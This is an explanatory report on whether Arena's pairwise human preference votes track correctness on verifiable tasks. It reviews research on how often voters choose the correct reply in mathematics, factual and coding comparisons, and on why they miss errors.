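# Why human preference votes may not track correctness on tasks with verifiable answers

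## What a pairwise vote is and what a verifiable task is

A pairwise preference vote is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these votes to rank models and train new ones. The best-known place to vote is Arena, a public website where anyone can send a request to two unnamed models and pick the reply they like more. Arena collects the same kind of vote on requests that have no right answer, such as one for a birthday poem, and on requests where a reply can be wrong, such as one for a sum, a date or a working piece of code.

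Surge AI reported a vote between two replies to a question about cake pans. One reply treated a 9-inch round pan as equal in size to a 9×13-inch rectangular pan, while the other correctly said that their volumes differ. The user voted for the first. Anyone can check this with the formula for the area of a circle. The round pan's base covers π × 4.5², or about 64 square inches, and the rectangular pan's covers 9 × 13 = 117 square inches, so at equal depth the round pan holds a little over half as much batter.

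Surge AI attributes the vote to the wrong reply looking more confident, but it quotes no explanation from the voter, so the motive is a guess. The company also has a stake in the matter, because it sells human-labelled data to AI developers, and Arena's chief executive counts it among the firms competing for the same customers' money, as Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). That stake does not affect the arithmetic, but one example chosen to make a case is not evidence of how common such votes are.

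### How a vote on Arena works

A user opens Arena's Battle Mode and types a prompt. The site suggests no questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is deliberate, to attract the varied requests people make in ordinary use. The site then picks two models and shows their answers side by side, with the models' names hidden. It picks new models and highly rated ones more often, according to *Hello from LMArena*, a June 2025 post from when the site was called LMArena.

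The user reads both answers and can continue the conversation with the same two models if the first round doesn't decide the matter. The user can vote for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad", or choose not to vote. After a vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings, so votes from a separate mode where people choose the two models by name are excluded. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a help page that the company last revised on 20 November, still describes this sequence.

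In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes, which Arena gathered on 53 models between April and July 2025. Answer A won 35.8% of the time and answer B won 36.7%. The remaining 27.5% were ties, including votes for "both bad". Arena uses a statistical model called Bradley–Terry to turn such votes into one strength score for each language model.

No one has to check an answer at any point. Arena's *How It Works* tells users to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Chiang and colleagues say that a record in their data contains the user's conversation with the two models and the vote. They don't list the voter's reason or a reference answer, which is a known correct answer that could be used to score the replies. The record would look the same whether the cake-pan voter trusted the wrong figure, liked the tone of the first reply, or misread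 the second.

### Why Arena's makers chose votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities opened the site as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced it with a first ranking that used the Elo system from chess. The group had earlier released its own chatbot, Vicuna, and evaluated it with OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the launch post on Arena's site, that method gave them no good way to keep adding models and updating the ratings.

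Tests with answer keys already existed. One of the most common was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In a December 2023 post, Arena's makers called such tests useful but doubted that they capture what people prefer or how open-ended real conversations are. Chiang and colleagues added that fixed questions can leak into the text on which developers train models, so a high score may come from having seen the answers. They also wrote that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. They asked voters to compare two answers instead of scoring each one partly because thousands of strangers would not score by the same standard, but each could say which answer they preferred.

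This is a good case for voting on open-ended chat. It is weaker for problems like the cake pans, where the correct answer is easy to establish and leakage is the only remaining worry that applies. Leakage can be avoided without a vote. Chiang and colleagues place the weekly programming contests on the website Codeforces in their map of evaluation methods among tests that are both fresh and scored against a correct answer.

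A pairwise vote needs no answer key, so a site that lets users type any prompt collects votes on tasks with verifiable answers along with everything else. Jung and colleagues found that programming and software development made up about 30% of the prompts in the 2025 data. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and some version of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

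The vote is meant to measure user satisfaction, and Arena has been fairly open about that. LMArena's 2025 post describes the leaderboard as showing which models people "genuinely prefer" and calls human preferences subjective. The text leaderboard is headed "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Anastasios Angelopoulos, a co-founder and the chief executive, argued in the January 2026 press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* that measuring AI's real utility means putting it in the hands of real users.

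Pairwise voting has several advantages. An answer key for a mathematics problem doesn't measure whether the explanation was easy to follow or whether the reply was much longer than the user wanted. Arena's voters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, so they know what they wanted. LMArena also says that around 70% of prompts each month are new, which makes it hard to prepare a model for them in advance.

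Arena does not pay its voters. LMArena argues that unpaid people vote out of genuine interest, which makes their votes good, while Surge AI argues that they have no incentive to be careful. Each could be right about different prompts. Someone who wants a poem for a friend's wedding will probably read both drafts closely, and no outside expert is better placed to choose between them. But people often ask for the conversion between two pan sizes because they don't know it, and interest alone doesn't enable them to judge which answer is correct.

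People also vote before they have used the answer. A cook who pours the batter for a 9×13 pan into a 9-inch round one will discover the mistake only after Arena has recorded the vote. So even as a measure of satisfaction, the vote captures only how content people are when they read an answer. This hardly matters for a poem, but it matters a good deal in coding, law and medicine, and in the same press release the company presents the platform as a source of insight into what models can do in those fields.

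In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Their site was later renamed LMArena, and on 28 January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users, it announced its present name, Arena. Five months later, Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that the platform had over 10 million monthly visitors and more than 82 million total votes across text, images, video and other categories. He also reported that the company was earning money from selling evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year, so Arena has a stake in people valuing votes, just as Surge AI has a stake in people doubting them. Arena (2026) counted 9,191,536 votes covering 422 models on the text leaderboard alone as of 18 November 2026.

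### Tasks with checkable answers

A verifiable task has an answer that a reference, test or proof can show to be right or wrong. The procedure that checks the answer is called a verifier, and it varies with the task.

- For a number, such as the area of a pan, the verifier compares the final figure with a reference answer. GSM-8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, works this way.
- A short fact also needs a reference. Surge AI's other published example turned on when Dorothy says a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning reply placed it at her first sight of the Emerald City and the losing reply, correctly, at her arrival in Oz. Watching the film settles it.
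- For a program, the verifier runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Programmers call these checks unit tests. Two programs can look nothing alike and both pass.
- For a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. It needs no model proof for comparison.

Researchers also call such tasks deterministic, meaning that the correct answer is fixed. A model may still answer 64 square inches on one attempt and 81 on the next.

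The subject of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it is verifiable. Jung and colleagues started with 8,035 prompts that Arena had labeled as mathematics and used a language model to select those with a well-defined answer that someone could check. Only 2,773 remained, about 35%. The 30% figure for programming isn't the share of verifiable tasks either. A request for a function that returns the first hundred primes is verifiable, but a request for a web page that looks more modern is at most partly verifiable, since a test can establish that the page loads and the buttons work but not whether it looks modern.

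Many prompts mix the two. Suppose someone asks how to reduce 16/64 and a model cancels the two sixes to get 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. A verifier that compares only final answers will accept the reply, but a pupil who learns the method from it will get other fractions wrong. A reply with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line might be more useful to that pupil. Formal proofs do not have this problem because the checker examines the reasoning itself.

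Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is easy to follow and the other has single-letter names and no comments, which makes it hard for a colleague to change later. Preferring the readable program is sound, but the tests don't measure readability. Tests can also miss errors. A sorting function may pass all its tests and still crash on an empty list if no test includes one, so "correct" means only that the code passed the verifier's checks.

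### Discriminative and non-discriminative pairs

When two models answer a verifiable task, a vote can show whether the voter chose correctly only if exactly one answer is correct. Such a pair is discriminative. If both answers are correct, or both incorrect, the pair is non-discriminative. The cake-pan replies were a discriminative pair. Two replies that both gave 64 and 117 square inches would have been non-discriminative, however much they differed in length or tone.

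Arena's four votes happen to line up with the four possible combinations. Someone who cared about correctness alone, and could always recognise it, would vote like this:

| Answer A | Answer B | Kind of pair | Vote on correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | discriminative | A is better |
| incorrect | correct | discriminative | B is better |
| correct | correct | non-discriminative | tie |
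| incorrect | incorrect | non-discriminative | both are bad |

Arena does not ask people to vote only on correctness. A user who gets two correct answers and votes for the clearer one has followed the instructions. That vote may be good evidence about clarity, but it gives no information about which model is more often right. Two incorrect answers can also differ in ways that matter. Someone who needs a rough figure has reason to prefer an estimate that is 1% off to one that is 50% off, although a strict verifier rejects both.

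In a discriminative pair, a voter can miss the difference by choosing the incorrect answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Any figure for how often voters find the correct answer therefore depends on whether it includes ties and "both are bad" votes.

Whether a pair is discriminative also depends on the verifier. If the verifier compares only final answers, the 16/64 reply that cancelled the sixes and one that divided top and bottom by 16 are both correct, so the pair is non-discriminative. A teacher who marks the working would fail the reply that cancelled the sixes, which would make the pair discriminative.

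Discriminative pairs seem to be the minority on Arena, at least in mathematics. Jung and colleagues had two language models grade the replies to their 2,773 checkable prompts, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the graders agreed. Exactly one reply was correct in 23% of these pairs, both were correct in 67%, and both were wrong in about 10%. The dropped pairs may well have been the harder ones, where it is more likely that one reply is right and the other wrong, so the true share of discriminative pairs could be somewhat higher. It would have to be far higher to change the conclusion that most votes on checkable mathematics compare two replies that are both right or both wrong.

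## How often voters choose the correct answer

Jung and colleagues (2026) reported that when one reply to a mathematics question was right and the other wrong, Arena's users voted for the right one 74% of the time. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how well Arena votes track correctness.

Jung and colleagues looked at how people had voted when exactly one reply was correct. Their result comes from the mathematics pairs on which their two graders, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed.

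| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Prompts that Arena labelled as mathematics | 8,035 |
| Prompts with a definite answer | 2,773 |
| Pairs on which both graders agreed | 2,143 |
| Discriminative pairs (23%) | about 493 |
| Votes for the correct reply (74%) | about 365 |

The last two counts are calculated from rounded percentages, so they could be off by about ten. With 493 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 78%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that every vote is independent. If some people voted many times, it should be a little wider.

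If all 493 votes named a winner, guessing at random would have scored about 50%. Voters would score 74% if just under half of them knew which reply was right and the rest guessed. Real voters don't divide so neatly, but some guessing is likely. People still named a winner 79% of the time when the prompt was just a greeting and the two replies hardly differed.

Jung and colleagues found the mistaken votes on problems with complex formulas and on calculations where precision matters, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. They don't break the votes down by problem type. Wrong answers to such problems can easily look reasonable. For example, a 20% discount followed by a further 10% takes 28% off the price, but few shoppers would find an answer of 30% odd.

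### Ties, dropped pairs and machine graders

Jung and colleagues don't say how they handled votes for a tie or "both are bad" when they calculated the 74%. The wrong reply won the other 26% if they excluded those votes, and less if they counted them. They say they excluded ties in two other analyses, but don't say so here. They also report that voters picked a winner in 56% of the pairs with two correct replies, which makes sense only if the total includes ties. So the 26% probably includes ties, though neither clue is conclusive.

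If 10% of the votes were ties or "both are bad", the wrong reply won only 16% of the time, and 82% of the people who named a winner chose correctly.

Including the 630 pairs on which the graders disagreed would instead lower the rate, since those pairs were probably harder than the rest. If half of them were discriminative and voters did no better than chance on that half, the overall rate would fall to about 65%.

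The graders produced the labels without reference answers, which seems to matter for at least one grader, GPT-5.2. In a test on school and textbook physics, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's marks were off by an average of 13.1% of the available marks when it worked alone, and by 8.3% when it had the official solution. Those error rates don't carry over directly, because giving partial marks to physics answers is a different task from deciding whether a final figure is right. Jung and colleagues had three people check a sample of the labels in the political neutrality part of their study, but they report no such check for mathematics.

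Requiring two graders to agree helps less than expected because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, which means the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are such a pair. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge passes a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake itself.

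Grading mistakes could make the 74% figure too low or too high. If the mistakes are unrelated to voters' preferences, the figure is too low. For instance, if the labels were swapped in 5% of pairs, a true rate of 77% would be measured as 74%. But a persuasive wrong solution might fool both the graders and the voter. The mistaken vote would then be counted as correct, and the true rate would be lower than 74%.

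None of this seems likely to lower the rate to 50%, and probably only the treatment of ties could raise it much above 80%.

### Factual questions

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by planting the errors themselves. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model write two answers, each several sentences long, to each of 100 factual prompts. They then changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, in one answer of each pair and tried to keep the style the same. They also corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight, and a reader has to spot this among many other dates, names and measurements.

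Three people then judged the pairs. When they named a winner, they chose the more accurate answer 77% of the time, which is close to the result for mathematics on Arena. They called 18% of the pairs ties. With ties included, they chose the more accurate answer in about 63% of all judgments and the one with the planted errors in 19%.

These people were not Arena users, and the two answers came from the same model and read alike, so they had little besides the facts to judge by. On Arena, a wrong reply often also differs from the right one in length and layout, which could help voters identify the wrong reply or mislead them.

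*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rate from a smaller test. Eight people each compared 12 pairs of answers, with access to the relevant background material. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72%, confidence interval 59% to 82%), they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct. The test used people's choices as the standard for checking whether the model's scores could be trusted, so it would be circular to use the result as proof that the people were right.

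Fact-checking ordinary conversations is slow and yields few cases. In a review of 50 conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) identified only 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and in two instances the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, which is far too few to estimate how often this happens. People can also reject a correct answer because they believe something else, even when they haven't overlooked anything. One user in the same study, who had asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, considered the accurate replies propaganda.

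A much larger study of Arena votes, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined 12,759 votes on conversations in which users stated a belief of their own. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user. In about half of the votes, the two replies agreed with the user equally. In the rest, the reply that agreed more won more often than it lost, by a margin of 8.6 percentage points across all the votes.

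When the user's claim was factual and true, the margin was 14.2 points. Voters may have recognised the truth, or they may have liked being told they were right. The margin was larger, at 23.4 points, when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. A liking for agreement therefore probably explains some of the preference for true answers too, although voters may judge moral and factual questions differently.

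### Large and small errors

Labeling replies only as right or wrong treats a reply with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely false. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) instead had a language model, GLM 5.2, score each reply's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Their data were 128,317 votes on English-language prompts, which Arena had collected in the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each vote from the replies' accuracy, length, formatting and tone, and from which language models wrote them.

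Compared with a perfect 10, the statistical model penalizes an accuracy score of 7 by 0.29, a 4 by 0.76, a 3 by 1.3 and a 2 by 1.9. If two replies differ only in accuracy and the voter doesn't reject both, the more accurate one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their penalties. For a voter with average tastes, this gives the following probabilities.

| More accurate reply | Less accurate reply | Chance that the more accurate one wins |
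|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 57% |
| 10 | 4 | 68% |
| 7 | 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 79% |
| 10 | 2 | 87% |

Voters usually notice when a reply is mostly wrong, but they barely favour a perfect reply over one with a moderate flaw. A reply that is one standard deviation longer but no more accurate wins 60% of the time, slightly more often than a reply that scores 10 for accuracy wins against one that scores 7. The 74% for mathematics may well be a similar average, over bad errors that most people catch and subtle ones that they mostly miss.

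Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. This number is less certain than the others because it depends on their assumption that nobody prefers an inaccurate reply. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate replies fits the data just as well. They also treat every vote as if it came from a different person, so some of the 16% may be people who usually care about accuracy but didn't when they cast that vote.

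The accuracy scores are rough too. When Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, the two graders put an estimated 81% of replies in the same band (low, middle or high), and they often disagreed about the middle band. Errors in the scores tend to make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are, as does the study's method of counting a tie as half a vote for each side. The study also covers every kind of prompt, including many with no checkable answer, and it isn't clear what an accuracy score measures for those.

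### Agreement with experts

An older way to test votes is to check whether more careful judges agree with them. For their 2024 paper on Arena, Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of 160 battles (Arena's term for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students judged the replies without knowing which model had written each one. They checked facts with tools such as a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

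The students agreed with Arena's voters between 73% and 83% of the time, and with each other between 79% and 90%. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

Those percentages are less impressive because the battles were lopsided. Arena's voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B, one of the weaker models, in 81.2% of battles, and the first student did so in 89.4%. Two raters voting independently at those rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75). The last column of the table gives this chance agreement for every pair of raters, assuming each vote named a winner.

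| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Raters | Actual agreement | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | voters and student 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | voters and student 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | the two students | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | voters and student 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | voters and student 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | the two students | 79.4% | 76% |

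Against Llama-2-13B, the voters agreed with the first student slightly less often than the win rates alone would produce. This doesn't mean they voted at random, because they couldn't see the models' names and so could favour GPT-4-Turbo only by noticing something better in its replies. But the agreement rate gives little evidence of whether they recognised the battles in which the weaker model did better.

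Even a high rate of agreement would not show that the votes were correct. Two people who both believe that a 9-inch round cake pan is as big as a 9×13-inch one would agree, and both would be wrong. Two people can also disagree about which of two correct replies is better without either making a mistake. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between the students to prompts with no right answer. They estimated the remaining gap between voters and students at 5 to 10 points and attributed it mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That gap is the part relevant to correctness, but they did not report how many battles involved such errors.

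The share of votes judged wrong also depends on how strict the second rater is. *SciArena* (2025) describes a site where people vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, and it includes a check of 133 of those votes. The reviewers called 98 votes clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable although another choice could be justified, and 12 (9%) wrong. A stricter reviewer who also counted the 23 acceptable votes as wrong would have reported 26%.

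Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them, which it labeled "52% Wrong" in a heading. It has not explained how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If ties counted, a high rate of disagreement is easy to reach, because two people who voted at random, but used each option as often as Arena's users do, would disagree about 66% of the time. If Surge AI compared only votes that named a winner, its result would mean that Arena's voters did slightly worse than a coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% figure for mathematics.

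Surge AI, which sells human ratings itself, also doesn't say that it limited the audit to questions with a right answer. Its two published examples, the cake pans and *The Wizard of Oz*, are factual errors that won a vote. The other 258 or so disagreements could be errors or differences of taste over things like poems and travel plans.

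## Why voters miss errors

When exactly one of two replies to a mathematics question was right, about a quarter of Arena's voters did not choose it. A voter may be unable to check the replies, may be able to check them but not do so, or may notice the mistake and still have a good reason to prefer the reply that contains it. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

### What a check involves

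A wrong answer takes no longer to read than a right one, but finding the error takes extra work, and how much depends on the task.

Some answers are easier to check than to work out. Suppose a price of £90 includes 20% sales tax and someone asks what the item costs before tax. One reply takes 20% off £90 and gets £72. The reply reads smoothly, but adding 20% to £72 gives £86.40, so it must be wrong. (The correct price is £75.) This check takes a single multiplication. Checking a square root is just as easy, because the voter only has to square it. Jung and colleagues found voters choosing wrongly on taxes and square roots, so some of those voters could probably have caught the error with a phone calculator. But to check the total interest on a 25-year mortgage, a voter would normally have to work it out again.

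A program is harder to check because the reader has to imagine inputs that aren't on the page. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed programmers a function that returns the values two lists share, each listed once. The function was followed by an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's output breaks a stated rule. The rule wrongly rejected correct output whenever a shared value appeared twice in the first list. A reader has to try a list such as 1, 1, 2 to see the problem, and only 10% of the people who judged this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

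Checking the citations in a factual answer takes much longer than reading it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers to simple factual questions averaged 168 words and 5.7 citations on a branch of Arena where the models can search the web. Most people can read a pair of these answers, about 340 words, in under two minutes. To check the pair's 11 or so citations, a voter would have to open each page, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Even at a minute per page, that would take 11 minutes, and it would show only whether the sources support the answer, not whether the sources are correct.

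A proof fails if any step fails, so a reader has to check every step, including any the writer passes over with "clearly". Testing examples can miss an error. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries only the first dozen values will find nothing wrong with a "proof" that it always gives a prime. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If the theorem is true and only the proof is faulty, no counterexample to the theorem exists, so the reader has to find the bad step. A proof checker can do this for a formal proof, but chatbots usually write proofs in ordinary prose.

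### How well programmers judge code

Developers who take their time can judge short programs well. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) assembled 660 pairs of programs in which one was correct and the other had failed a test. They also built pairs that differed in speed or security. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair by majority vote. Each developer spent an average of 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair, and the team's notes mention testing programs by hand.

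Liu and colleagues report 84.9% accuracy for correctness, counting each undecided pair as half right. The table shows the undecided pairs separately, using the margins Liu and colleagues give with their scores.

| Property | Right choice | Undecided | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Speed | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |

When the developers named a winner on correctness, they were right 93% of the time. Differences in style may have helped them, because a person had written every correct program and a language model every incorrect one.

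The developers did much worse on the pairs that differed in security. They called most of those pairs equally secure, although an automated analyser had found a vulnerability in one program of each pair. They still rated their confidence as high or very high every time. A vulnerability doesn't stop a program from working, so trying the program out doesn't reveal it.

Liu and colleagues estimate that collecting three judgments this careful costs $6.10 per pair, assuming California's minimum wage. If 30% of Arena's 9.2 million text votes concern programming, as in the 2025 data, judging those pairs the same way would cost about $17 million. Hiring experienced developers would cost more, since they earn far more than the minimum wage.

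Kaufman and colleagues found much weaker judgment when they asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to accept or reject ten assertions each. The participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident either way, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

A voter who judged a correct and an incorrect assertion separately at these rates would accept both 38% of the time (0.739 × 0.51). In a pairwise vote, that person would then have to choose on some other basis, such as which was easier to read.

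Several differences could explain why Liu's developers did so much better. They knew they were looking for the correct program, they had a second program for comparison, and the majority rule cancelled out some individual mistakes. They also spent longer on each pair than Kaufman's participants, who spent a little over two minutes on each assertion.

An older experiment more closely resembles an Arena vote. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human-written answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. They could search the web and run code, but not look up the question on Stack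 Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

Participants failed to recognise an incorrect answer 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons, and when they preferred ChatGPT's, it was wrong in 77% of cases. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so people who ignored correctness would have been wrong in about 63% of the cases where they chose ChatGPT. Participants made only about 20 such choices, so the difference between 63% and 77% could be chance. Still, the results don't suggest that people chose ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

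Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of the answers that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave to 517 programming questions. Current models are far more accurate, but that doesn't necessarily make a voter's task easier, since the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Does running the code help?

All of Kabir's participants tried out code from at least one answer, but they still missed errors. They had the most trouble when an answer was hard to test or when checking it meant reading long documentation.

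*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a site like Arena that runs both programs and shows voters the results. Voters can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. To show why this matters, the paper describes two photo gallery programs that are hard to tell apart as code. When they run, only one shows a working grid of photos.

Their experiment on the value of running code, however, varied only what language models saw. The models predicted 4,731 votes by people who had run the programs, first from the code alone and then with the output as well. Seeing the output raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from 56.7% to 62.3%. Most of the other models improved too, although one dropped from 57.3% to 46.8%. This is good evidence that the output influenced the votes, but it doesn't show that the votes became more accurate, because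 the experiment uses the votes themselves as the right answers.

The improvement also depended on the type of program. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55.0% to 71.8% on diagrams, but only from 52.0% to 57.9% on algorithmic problems. People can see when a diagram is missing half its boxes, but they have to run a sorting function on an empty list to find out that it crashes.

Running the code probably improves votes, especially on programs with visible faults. To find hidden faults, voters also need to know what to try. The results from developers in Liu and colleagues' study suggest that programmers can do this for short, self-contained functions, although the study did not compare them with developers who only read the code.

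### Expertise and time

Experience made little difference in the coding experiments. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting wrong answers about it, although their 12 participants were too few to rule one out. Everyone in both experiments could program, so the results don't show that someone who has never written code would do as well.

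Specialist knowledge may matter more when a layperson could not follow the source that settles the question. *SciArena* started with 102 researchers as voters, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, on the view that ordinary voters lacked the expertise to judge answers about scientific literature. Reviewers called few of the site's votes wrong, but their check doesn't measure how much worse lay voters would have done.

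More time seems to help, though it is hard to say how much. In the assertion experiment, people who spotted a faulty assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while people who accepted one spent 97 seconds. But some of the extra time may have gone into checking an error they already suspected. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other developers to think aloud as they worked, and these developers mostly looked for a counterexample after they suspected a fault. Wen and colleagues tested people's judgment under a time limit, in an experiment on the effects of training that a later section describes.

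How people use the time may matter more. The ten developers made 50 judgments in total. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 where they relied at least partly on intuition, and in 4 of the other 38.

### Votes without a check

Arena's unpaid voters don't have to check the replies, and when the site was new they didn't have to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They face no penalty for a careless vote, and the site doesn't tell them which reply was correct, so those who vote for a wrong answer may never find out.

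*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the models' names until after the vote keeps voters from judging a model by its reputation. But it also removes a useful clue. Someone who asks about drug interactions because they know nothing about them might sensibly trust the model with the better record, but on Arena they have only the two replies. Voters who ask how many r's are in "strawberry" can spot a wrong answer much more easily, because they are usually testing the models and can count the letters themselves.

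Some votes may involve no judgment. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, observe that Arena's filters mostly target bots, so a real person who clicks at random could easily get through. When they replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones, one of the three models they followed rose five places in the ranking, one fell five places and one stayed where it was. Random votes narrow the gaps between scores without favouring any model, so models with similar scores can easily change places.

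Nobody knows the real share of such votes, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, but it may not be negligible even in a paid experiment. Kaufman and colleagues gave participants a $12 gift card and still discarded 20 of 106 submissions because those participants failed an attention check or did not meet another entry condition.

Random clicking probably explains only a small part of the missed errors, though. A random choice between two replies is right half the time. If 10% of the votes on Arena's discriminative mathematics pairs were random, removing them would raise the share of correct votes only from 74% to about 77%.

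A more common problem may be that people read both replies with some attention but accept a good explanation instead of checking the answer. Even people who need generated code for their own work do this. In interviews for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), five researchers described reading generated code line by line, but four relied on the model's explanation. One of them had trusted a function ChatGPT suggested because "it gave a good paragraph about it".

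Kaufman and colleagues tested whether explanations help by adding a comment to most of the assertions. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve people's judgment. People were less accurate with comments that left out part of the rule than with exact comments, and more confident than people who had no comment.

Platforms could discourage careless votes by asking for a short written reason, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but some people would then stop voting. Identifying careless voters by how often they disagree with others is less promising, because careful raters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students agreed little more than chance would predict. On verifiable tasks, a platform could use a simpler test by occasionally showing voters a pair with a known error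 and checking whether they notice it.

### Citations as a substitute for checking

Voters on Search Arena favoured answers with more citations, even when the citations did not support the claims. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes there between March and May 2025. For roughly 800 conversations, they had a language model open the cited pages and label each claim according to whether the page supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They estimated how votes related to the number of citations of each kind.

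Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. An answer that is one unit ahead in either kind on the study's scale, and otherwise equal to its rival, wins about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, perhaps because there were too few of them to measure one.

This is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways that voters noticed. The "irrelevant" label also covers some near misses, such as a page on a related subject or a claim that goes slightly beyond its source, and a voter who opened such a page might reasonably have been satisfied. But if most voters had followed the links, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones. The near-equal coefficients make more sense if voters took a citation as a sign that someone could check the claim,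 without checking it themselves.

Showing the supporting passage next to each claim would let voters read the evidence without having to search for it. It wouldn't help with claims that need several sources or with sources that are wrong.

### Preferring the answer with the error

Voters sometimes notice an error and vote for the answer anyway. Suppose one program has a misspelled variable name that takes five seconds to fix, and the other is correct but needs software that the voter's employer doesn't allow. The first program fails every test but is more useful to the voter, so it is reasonable to prefer it. More expertise, more time or better tools would not change this vote.

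People also have reasonable preferences that have little to do with how much an answer helps them get the right result. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve coding tasks, either alone or with help from one of seven language models. Hidden tests checked each solution for correctness. Among those who could chat with a model, people using CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than people using the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Yet participants copied code from 27% of the larger model's messages and 29% of the smaller one's.

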